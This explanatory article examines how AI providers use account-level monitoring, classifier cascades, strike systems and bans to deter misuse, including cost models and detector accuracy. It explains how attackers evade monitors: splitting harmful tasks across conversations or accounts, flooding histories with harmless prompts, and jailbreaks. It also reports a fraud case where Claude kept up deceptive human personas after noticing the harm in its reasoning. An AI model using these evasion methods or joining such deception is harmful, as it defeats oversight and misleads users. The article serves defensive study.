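# Account monitoring and bans by AI providers as a substitute for consequences to attackers

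## Why a failed attempt costs an attacker little

In account monitoring, an AI provider (a company that runs an AI model and gives others access to it) tracks what each customer does over time and acts against those who misuse the model. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), usually with an account, which the provider uses to log their requests and bill them if the service is paid. Many providers also run classifiers, models that score a request or an answer for a given kind of harm, such as help with malware. If an account's scores suggest misuse, the provider can limit how many requests it can send per hour or day (a rate limit), suspend it temporarily, or ban it permanently.

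Account monitoring and bans are meant to fill a gap that refusals leave. A model that refuses a harmful request stops only that request. The person who sent it can open a new conversation, reword the request and try again, and ten refused attempts may take a few minutes of typing. Each new conversation starts from the same point as the last unless the product carries over notes from earlier chats.

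### Four consequences that go missing

People have more defences against a swindler than language models do. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) ask why a drive-through worker would refuse to hand a customer the cash drawer, when a customer can talk a language model into comparable things. They attribute the difference to several layers of human defence: instinct, the norms and trust signals that develop through repeated dealings, and institutional procedures such as approvals and escalation to a manager. Repeated dealings matter most for the consequences an attacker faces, because people remember who helped them and who broke a promise, and they reward or punish accordingly. According to the essay, language models do not develop such defences from repeated interactions.

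People can still be fooled. The same essay describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees. But trying to fool a person differs from trying to fool a chatbot in what happens after an attempt fails. Suppose a con artist walks into a restaurant claiming to be an auditor from head office, and the shift manager sees through it. She will recognize him next time and can warn the other branches. The owner can bar him, and either of them can call the police. He can foresee all this, so it discourages even a first attempt. By default, someone who types a similar lie into a chat window faces none of these consequences.

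Providers have a substitute for each. The substitute for memory is account-level monitoring, which adds up signs of misuse over everything one account does. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) observes that standard monitors look at each conversation in isolation. In the study, the defender can also follow a user's requests across conversations, provided they come from a stable account or identifier. That condition matters a lot because the provider's memory is tied to the account, which the person behind it can abandon.

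Among people, a swindler's reputation reaches those who have never met him. The nearest equivalent for AI providers is to publish reports on the misuse campaigns they find and share what they know with other companies. Bans stand in for exclusion, with identity checks to make a return harder, and referral to the police stands in for legal risk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process. The company's investigators detect suspicious activity, reconstruct what the user was doing, work out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share them "when relevant" with governments, partners and the public. The ban has no such qualifier because a provider can close an account without knowing who is behind it. Prosecution requires identifying the person, as does most of what people ordinarily mean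 by a reputation.

### Deterrence as an expected cost

How much these substitutes achieve depends on how people respond to the prospect of a penalty. The economist Gary Becker gave the question its standard form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility the person gets from money. The expected utility of the offence is then

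EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p·f, so the penalty matters only through the product p·f. A 1% chance of losing $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $100 both amount to an expected loss of $20.

Becker showed that a person who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the severity of punishment, while a person who dislikes risk responds more to severity. Early estimates from US state data on seven felonies usually found that probability had the larger effect, and he inferred that offenders were, on balance, risk-lovers in the range of punishments then in use. His analysis also implies that, because catching people is expensive, the cheapest policy can be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. This holds if offenders are indifferent to risk and raising the punishment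 costs society little by comparison.

An AI provider cannot follow that advice. The heaviest penalty it can impose on its own is closing an account, and the attacker then loses roughly the money and effort needed to get another one. Because f is capped so low, deterrence has to come mostly from p.

Criminology seems to offer some reassurance about penalties as mild as a ban. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which restates earlier reviews including his much-cited one of 2013, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime and that the severity of what follows matters much less. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's digest of the 2013 review, ranks the chance of being caught far above even draconian punishment. Most of the studies of severity that Nagin trusts found little evidence that harsher punishment deters. In Florida, offending showed no statistically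 detectable drop at 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. In a national survey, young men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of majority, but there was no convincing change in the offences they reported committing. California's three-strikes law had more effect, since people who faced a third strike had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the prison years this required probably far outweighed the benefit.

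The penalty still matters. Nagin discusses a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of a short spell in jail got people to pay. That penalty was both highly certain and unpleasant, and he concludes that the consequence need not be draconian, "just sufficiently costly". He explains that certainty works partly because an arrest brings censure from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing. These informal consequences may far exceed the formal ones, and they can begin with the arrest itself, whatever the sentence. A ban on an account opened under a throwaway email address has none of these effects. Part of the deterrent effect that criminologists attribute to certainty therefore depends on people having one name that they cannot easily change.

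### What free names do to trust

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens to cooperation when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name for free. The 1999 version uses a game with a large population of players. In each round, players are paired at random, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can see the full record of every name but not who is using it.

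If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who behaved in the last round, and defecting against anyone who did not. A player who cheats gains one extra point in the current round but loses two points in the next, if he is still in the game. Unless turnover is very high, everyone cooperates and the average payoff is 1 point per round.

A rule that tells everyone to treat newcomers well fails when names are free. A cheater can take his 2 points, drop the name and come back as a newcomer. Under a harsher rule, once anyone defects, everyone defects from then on. This sustains full cooperation in theory, but a single accidental or malicious defection ends that cooperation.

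What survives is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player may, some of the time, defect, so that the newcomer loses a point instead of gaining one. They set the frequency at the lowest level that works, where the one-point gain from cheating just equals the expected loss from starting again as a newcomer. In a large population where mistakes are rare, that frequency is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), and the average payoff per round comes to

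V = 1 − α/(2 − α).

If α = 0.1, players stay ten rounds on average. Established players then exploit about 58% of the newcomers they meet, and V is about 0.95, so each player loses roughly half a point over a whole stay. The paper's main theorem is that no other equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and there is an occasional mistake or malicious player.

The dues of half a point are meant to punish cheaters who come back under new names, but they also fall on honest newcomers, because the record gives no way to tell the two apart. Reducing the dues for newcomers would also reduce them for returning cheaters. Friedman and Resnick illustrate the harm to newcomers with an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to supply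 information so that a coordinator could verify that they had premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers, who were presumably real parents of premature babies.

An entry fee for each new name can replace the dues, and it would work without any mistreatment if everyone valued money equally. In the paper's example, however, a given sum is worth a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Cheating gains one point, so a fee that deters a rich player must be worth more than 100 points to a poor one, whose entire stay is worth at most 10 at α = 0.1. A fee that deters the rich therefore excludes the poor. Friedman and Resnick add that even the best available fee will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the wealthiest. Their preferred remedy is a pseudonym that an intermediary issues only once to each person, similar to the identity checks that AI providers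 now use. They also mention a deposit that a player forfeits for misbehaving, but they favor a fee over a deposit because a deposit needs a central authority to judge the case, which an AI provider is on its own service.

The game differs from AI misuse in one important way. Its players want to stay and do well, so losing a good reputation hurts them, whereas a person who wants a single forbidden answer has no use for a good reputation. For him, distrust of new accounts is an obstacle, and it is useful to know how much it hinders him.

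### The account cost of one success

A rough estimate needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that a harmful request leads to a ban, c the cost of replacing a banned account, and s the probability that a harmful request succeeds, meaning that the attacker gets the help he asked for. Each request then costs him c·p in lost accounts, on average. He needs 1/s requests, on average, for each success. Multiplying the two gives

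expected account cost per success = c·p/s.

The figures below are purely illustrative. They assume that a replacement account costs $20 and that 5% of harmful requests succeed.

| Chance of a ban per request (p) | Average requests per account | Average successes per account | Account cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | $4 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | $20 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.25 | $80 |

The middle columns show why the cost per success varies so much. When p is 1%, an account lasts long enough to yield five successes, so its $20 cost is spread across them. When p is 20%, the attacker uses up four accounts for every success. Doubling p, doubling c or halving s each doubles the cost per success, and these effects multiply. A provider that doubles the chance of a ban, doubles the cost of a new account and halves the success rate therefore makes each success eight times as expensive.

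Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a similar calculation using hours instead of dollars. A developer employs a red team to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they need. Because constant real bans would make the results erratic, the developer leaves the team's accounts open, tells members when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A separate team determines the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks a banned user would face when opening a new account. The penalty corresponds to c, and hours may well be the better unit for an amateur, who has more time than money.

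Both versions are simplified. The formula above counts only replacement accounts, so it omits the first account, usage fees and the attacker's labour. If each attempt takes $1 of fees and time, the cost per success becomes (c·p + 1)/s, which with the same illustrative numbers is $24 at a 1% chance of a ban and $100 at 20%. When bans are rare, fees and time can therefore cost the attacker several times as much as the bans do. The formula also omits legal risk. If one ban in 10,000 led to a prosecution that cost the attacker $100,000, each ban would cost an average of $10 more, which is half the price of a replacement account.

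The weakest assumption is that requests are independent. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban, so p rises with each further attempt on the same account. The attacker also learns. Clymer and colleagues use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that turns any question into a prompt the model answers as if it had no safeguards. For an attacker who has one, s is close to 1 and the account cost of a success drops to c·p, which is 20 cents at a 1% chance of a ban and $4 at a 20% chance.

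Whether a price of $4 or $80 per success deters an attacker depends on what a success is worth to them. Someone who is merely curious will rarely pay $80. A fraud ring that expects thousands of dollars from one good answer will treat it as a business expense, and even the inexperienced lone actor whom Clymer and colleagues describe, with up to $30,000 to spend, could in principle buy about 375 successes at that price. To account for these differences, they estimate a distribution of how much effort would-be attackers are willing to spend. A price increase then deters only the attackers whose limit is below the new price.

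## Flagging harmful requests and counting them against an account

A harmful request can lead to a ban only if the provider notices it, ties it to an account and judges it serious enough to act on. The process is roughly as follows. A classifier that needs little compute checks every request together with the model's answer, and a stronger model examines the exchanges the classifier flags. The provider then blocks the answer while the model is still writing it, or reviews the exchange afterwards. A confirmed violation goes on the account's record as a strike or a higher risk score, and if the record looks bad enough, a person investigates.

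The first two steps exist because checking is expensive. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which checked all traffic with full-sized classifiers, raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The problem in the later steps is that even a very accurate check makes many mistakes when almost everyone it examines is innocent.

### Two checks instead of one

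*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with.

The first generation used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the team tried a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is writing. This exchange classifier was harder to get past, but it took 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier could flag exchanges more readily, because a flagged exchange went to the larger classifier instead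 of being refused.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe turns these into an estimate of harm:

P(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b).

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for a list of weights learned in training, b for a constant, and σ for a function that converts any number into a probability. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

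A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens. The training labels cover only whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can open with the same sentences as an innocent one. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give higher scores to those opening sentences. The team therefore gives most weight in training to the points where the probe's scores are highest, so the probe can still give a harmless opening a low score.

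When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final decision uses a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. An alert from the probe alone is therefore very weak evidence against a user, since someone who sent 100 ordinary queries could expect to set off five or six.

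Other providers use similar cascades. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, places its probes in the same tradition of cheap checks backed by stronger models. According to *Exstill* (2026), which compares the companies' methods, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination outperforms Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first check that instead sorts conversations by topic. Those that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risk go to a "safety reasoner", a model that decides which kind of threat, if any, an answer belongs to and blocks high-risk answers.

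### How Constitutional Classifiers++ performed

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each version of the system. The attackers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, its answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries refused |
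|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4.0 would add roughly 1% in computation.

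The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thinner. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a method that worked on all eight questions. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If the final system had been no better than the first generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards along the way. Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

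The paper defines the 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, harmless or not, though Anthropic describes it as the rate "on harmless queries". Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the paper puts the first-generation classifiers, as set up for this comparison, at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is a rough upper limit on false alarms per query, but the precision, or share of flags that are correct, remains unknown.

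### From a flag to a strike

Blocking a request in real time prevents the harm, but it also shows the user that something set off the safeguards, and the provider has only moments to decide. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI pauses the answer partway through while a second check runs, then either resumes it or stops it for good. Review afterwards can take longer and draw on more of what the user has done, but by then the user has the answer. Providers combine the two. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into those to allow, monitor or block. A user can therefore receive an answer and still have the request recorded against their account.

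Providers disclose much less about what happens to the account after that. Anthropic uses classifier results to decide when to add instructions that steer the model's reply and when to stop a reply altogether. It also investigates "patterns of violations" and may take further measures against the account. *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary on the software developer site C# Corner, lists warnings and terminations for repeated violations as examples of such measures.

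OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts, such as efforts to chain software exploits together, count against the account, as does a pattern of escalation towards harmful outcomes. OpenAI may respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking requests more strictly, inviting the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, removing some capabilities, or suspending or banning the account.

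One of these responses, refusing more of a flagged user's requests, can hinder an attacker well before any ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. For cyber requests, the stricter setting rules out most dual-use help, which serves both defenders and attackers. A flag can thus lower the chance that the same person's next request succeeds, which raises the average number of accounts an attacker uses up for each success.

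These descriptions show what the companies have built or say they may do, but not how often they do it or how accurately. OpenAI states that it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" against biological misuse, but its description of enforcement gives no thresholds, account-level error rates or numbers of bans. An outsider cannot work out from it how likely a harmful request is to lead to a ban. Google's paper is about classifiers and does not specify what the company does with a flagged account.

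An account may also be the wrong unit for counting harmful requests, because many people reach a model through another company's app, and all their requests arrive under that company's API account. OpenAI lets these companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that it can act against one end user without cutting off the whole app. If a company omits the identifier, one abusive user's requests are counted together with those of thousands of ordinary users.

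### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people trying to misuse the model. Its detector has 90% recall, meaning it flags 90% of the malicious accounts, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 900 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, and its precision is

900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%.

Eleven of every twelve flagged accounts are innocent, although the detector clears 99.9% of innocent accounts. The cause is the low base rate of malicious accounts. Innocent accounts outnumber them by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of innocent accounts produces far more flags than correctly flagging most of the malicious ones.

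A provider that banned every flagged account would therefore remove far more legitimate customers than attackers. Having a person review all 10,899 cases instead, at 15 minutes each, would take more than a year of full-time work.

A second signal can help a lot. Before any flag, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an innocent one (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 11. If a second detector is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, its flag multiplies the odds by 900 again, to about 81 to 1.

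| Rule for acting on an account | Malicious accounts caught | Innocent accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Second flag from an equally good, independent detector | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| Second flag from a weaker independent signal (70% recall, 5% false positives) | 630 | 500 | 56% |
| Second flag, where 30% of wrongly flagged accounts draw another | 810 | 3,000 | 21% |

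Even the weak signal in the third row, which would be useless by itself, raises precision from 8% to 56%. But requiring two flags lets through 370 of the 1,000 attackers in that row, instead of 100.

The last row shows what happens if the two detectors' mistakes are related. The second detector still flags 90% of the remaining malicious accounts, but it also flags 30% of the innocent accounts that the first wrongly flagged. Because a malicious account is then only three times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, the second flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 3 instead of 900.

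### Why repeated flags often share a cause

The simplest second signal is another flag from the same classifier on the same account, which is the idea behind a strike system. If a check wrongly flags 0.05% of queries and its mistakes fall at random, an innocent user who sends 1,000 queries has a 39% chance of at least one flag, a 1.4% chance of at least three, and about a 0.02% chance of at least five. A one-strike rule would therefore penalize many innocent heavy users, while a five-strike rule would seem to penalize very few.

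But some users are wrongly flagged more often than others. A toxicologist, for example, routinely asks questions that resemble a poisoner's. Suppose the same overall number of wrong flags falls entirely on the 1% of users whose jobs involve subjects close to forbidden ones. The check then flags 5% of their queries, or about 50 out of 1,000, and practically all of these users exceed five strikes. With 10 million accounts, that is 100,000 innocent people, a hundred times the number of attackers in the example. Raising the limit to ten or twenty strikes would hardly help them.

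Providers know that they block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests and that its classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. A wide margin is reasonable for a single answer, since a mistake means one refused request. But if every such block also counts as a strike, the same margin puts a security researcher's account at risk. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and directs verified defenders to its vetted-access programmes, which in effect establishes who they are before flags accumulate.

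A better score would count separate causes instead of flags. A provider may learn little more from twenty flags raised by one afternoon's work on one project than from the first, but it learns more from flags on unrelated subjects or from detectors built in different ways. OpenAI trains Astra's own refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but gives no measure of how well this worked. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for their own safeguards. They found that their probe and their external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less alike than two external classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks. Because the comparison used attempts by hired attackers, it shows that the two checks tend to miss different attacks, but not whether they wrongly flag different innocent people, which matters more for strikes.

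Flags on an attacker's requests can also be correlated, with the opposite result. Someone who finds a kind of request that the classifier misses can send any number of them without being flagged. The 10% of malicious accounts that a detector misses are probably not a random sample, and may well belong to the most skilled attackers.

### What a reworded request leaves behind

Counting flagged requests against an account is most useful against someone who fails, rewords the request and tries again. In 2025 OpenAI tested a safety monitor for its models o3 and o4-mini. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts, according to *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. But the test did not account for users who try again in different words, and OpenAI relied on human oversight to catch them.

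If each new wording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only 53 attempts for an even chance of success. But on average, he would have 76 prompts blocked for each one that worked. A check that judges each prompt alone ignores those failures, whereas a provider that tracks accounts can count them. If the provider closed accounts at the tenth blocked prompt, only about one account in eight would get anything through first.

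Attackers learn from refusals, so the figures would favour the provider less against a patient attacker, but learning takes repeated attempts. In tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, attackers averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the 30 hours spent finding the one high-risk vulnerability would have involved about 3,400 attempts. The tests measured the classifiers, not a strike system, but if one attempt in a hundred had counted as a strike, an attacker using a single account would have collected more than 30 strikes before finding the vulnerability.

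Repeated refusals can also change how a provider interprets the rest of an account's activity. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "repeated refusal-bypass attempts" among the threats that operators should monitor. A single refused question about a pathogen may come from a student, but ten versions of it, each with a new justification, are harder to explain that way. If the eleventh version gets an answer, the ten earlier refusals give a reviewer a reason to examine that exchange even though every classifier passed it.

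Honest users also reword refused questions, especially when the refusal was a mistake, and a score that counted every retry would penalize them. To distinguish them from attackers, a provider has to look at what changed between versions. A nurse who adds that she works in a poisons unit has supplied a fact that someone might check, whereas a person who claims to be a nurse, then a novelist, then a police officer has undermined all three claims, even though each message might seem reasonable in a separate conversation.

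Judgments like these are the main reason to keep people at the end of the process, and the earlier steps determine how many cases reach them. With the two independent detectors in the table, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each account needs about five weeks to review all 820. With the related detectors, the same reviewer needs nearly six months for 3,810 accounts. Besides classifiers, Anthropic also uses intelligence partners and public sources to find suspicious activity. These leads matter when each of an attacker's requests looks innocent on its own, because that attacker collects no strikes.

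## Finding misuse that is spread over many conversations

A strike system works only if an attacker sends at least one request that looks harmful, and he may never need to. Many harmful projects consist largely of steps that also serve innocent purposes. Someone who asks for each step in a new conversation, with a plausible reason, gives a classifier little to flag. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A burglar could likewise ask one neighbour when a family goes on holiday, another whether the family has a dog and a third who collects the post, and none of them would hear anything worth reporting. A model that starts every conversation afresh and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time are in the same position as each neighbour, while the attacker keeps all the answers.

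### Harm that no single conversation reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian user built phishing pages and spying software with Claude through free accounts under 16 one-person organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent after the user split the work into harmless-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

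The same report describes a fraud in which the operator did not need to split up the work. A China-based studio advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, although it used Claude to run about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two a second. Users paid for messages with in-app coins. The studio also hired people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured suspicious users.

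Each exchange resembled a chat with a companion bot, a common product whose customers know what they are talking to. The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-play set-up, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The fraud was in what the studio had told its users elsewhere. Anthropic said the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". That may be slightly too strong. The studio also instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and in a few sampled cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before continuing in character. But a legitimate role-play app might also instruct a character not to break the illusion, so the instruction alone would have been weak evidence.

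The two cases call for different kinds of monitoring. A provider has to add up the different things one person has obtained to catch the Iranian user, while catching the dating apps requires noticing a very large number of very similar conversations.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured what an attacker gains by splitting a project. They chose two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device, and had each divided into smaller tasks. They gave the tasks to nine models in three ways: all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new conversation. Each new conversation included only the earlier results it needed. They ran every combination of goal, model and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. Another language model scored the results against a checklist, and a run counted as a success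 if it earned at least half the points.

On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when the model received everything in one message, 26% when the tasks came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when they came in separate conversations. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the tasks were spread more widely. But separation also caused some runs to fail, because a later conversation lacked something an earlier one should have produced.

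Moving from one message to separate conversations thus doubled the success rate s, which halves the account cost per success, c·p/s. The chance of a ban, p, probably falls too, because innocent-looking conversations draw fewer flags.

The results behind these averages vary widely, and splitting made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score of half the points can still leave the attacker well short of anything that works. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the 50% threshold is a convention and that a different one would change the percentages. The rise from one way of asking to the next is better evidence than any single figure, because the tasks and scoring stayed the same.

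An expert divided the work into tasks for that study, but the covert-misuse benchmark by Brown and colleagues suggests that an amateur might also be able to use the technique. In the benchmark, a small open model without safeguards split a dangerous question into several innocuous ones, sent them to a stronger, well-guarded model, and used the replies to produce a final answer. The small model lacked the knowledge to answer the original question itself.

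The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and an improved version of splitting raised it to 50.6%. Part of that last score is luck, since the small model got about 30% right when it handled every stage alone. Splitting had less of an advantage over jailbreaks on models that were easier to jailbreak. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks reached 88.7% and splitting 82%. Better refusals will therefore push attackers towards splitting.

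### Counting what an account has obtained

Isak and Dressman also built a detector, Magnet, which gives their paper its name. It records what users have received, regardless of what they say they want. Experts first list attacks and the components each requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's side of the conversation and records, as a string of ones and zeros, which components the assistant supplied. Magnet then combines all of an account's strings with a bitwise OR, so a component is marked 1 if the assistant supplied it in any session. It flags the account when the combined string contains a chosen share of any attack's components.

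Suppose an attack has four components and the threshold is 75%. An account has four sessions. One supplies the first component, two supply the second and one supplies the third:

1000 OR 0100 OR 0100 OR 0010 = 1110.

The account now has three of the four components (75%), and Magnet flags it. The repeated component did not affect the result, and a hundred harmless sessions in between, each recorded as 0000, would not have affected it either. The flag also lists the components and the sessions they came from, so a reviewer can check why the account was flagged.

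Suppose the attacker uses one account for the first two sessions and another for the last two. The combined strings are 1100 and 0110. Each account has only half the components, so neither reaches the threshold, although the attacker has everything he had before. He needs only one more account, which he can keep using because nothing has led to a ban. Isak and Dressman tested Magnet with a single user ID per attacker and list this as a limitation. To detect this, the provider would have to link the accounts, for instance through a shared payment card.

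Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch both accounts, but it would also flag many more innocent people, because each component has ordinary uses. If 5% of honest users have at some time received any given component, and receiving one does not affect the chance of receiving another, then about 0.05% of honest users will have at least three of the four, and 1.4% will have at least two. Among 10 million accounts, the lower threshold would raise the number of innocent people flagged from about 4,800 to about 140,000.

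Time has a similar effect, because the combined string only gains ones. If years of use raised the share of honest users with each component from 5% to 20%, about 2.7% of honest users would have three or more, and Magnet would flag about 270,000 of them even at the higher threshold. A provider could let old entries expire, but then an attacker could wait for them to expire.

### How well Magnet did

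The comparison tested Magnet and two other detectors on 336 user histories, using the same language model to make the judgments for all three. One of the other two judged each session alone. The second picked out the 20 messages in a user's history that most resembled descriptions of known attacks and judged them together.

To rank them, Isak and Dressman used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

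F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector that judged sessions one by one had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. Its F1 was 61.0%, lower than the plain average of the two, which is 70.4%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
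| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

The last two columns and Magnet's precision are calculated from the published percentages, assuming the balanced test set had 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, which caught 46 more attacks. Replacing the 20 messages with Magnet's list of components caught another five and avoided one false alarm, which is too small a difference to establish that Magnet is the better method.

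The balance of the test set also makes every detector in the table look better than it would in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) do not use F1 in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* because F1, like precision, depends on how common misuse is. Six false alarms among 168 harmless histories is a rate of 3.6%. With 1,000 attackers among 10 million accounts, as before, a detector with that rate and Magnet's recall would flag 750 attackers and about 357,000 innocent people. Its precision would be 0.2%, and its F1 would fall from 84% to 0.4%.

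The true rate of false alarms on ordinary users may well be lower, because the harmless half of the test included failed attacks as well as everyday chats. But at least half of Magnet's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent account in 13,000, and a test with 168 harmless histories is too small to establish a rate that low. On this evidence, a provider could use Magnet to choose which accounts to review, but not which to ban.

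The experts' lists also limit Magnet, which can recognize only attacks that someone has already broken down into components. The study covered just two kinds of harm. Magnet missed a quarter of the attackers, even though they did not try to adapt to the detector.

### What to keep from a long history

A provider that looks for misuse across conversations has to decide how much of each customer's history to give a classifier. Brown and colleagues tried using the most recent part, but found that an attacker could easily evade this by sending enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out of the recent history. They therefore kept the 30 most suspicious-looking prompts from the user's whole history, however old, and had a model judge them together.

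The team measured the improvement by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for prompts judged one at a time to 0.86 for the collection of 30. With a smaller classifier that the team had trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be capable enough to relate the prompts to one another.

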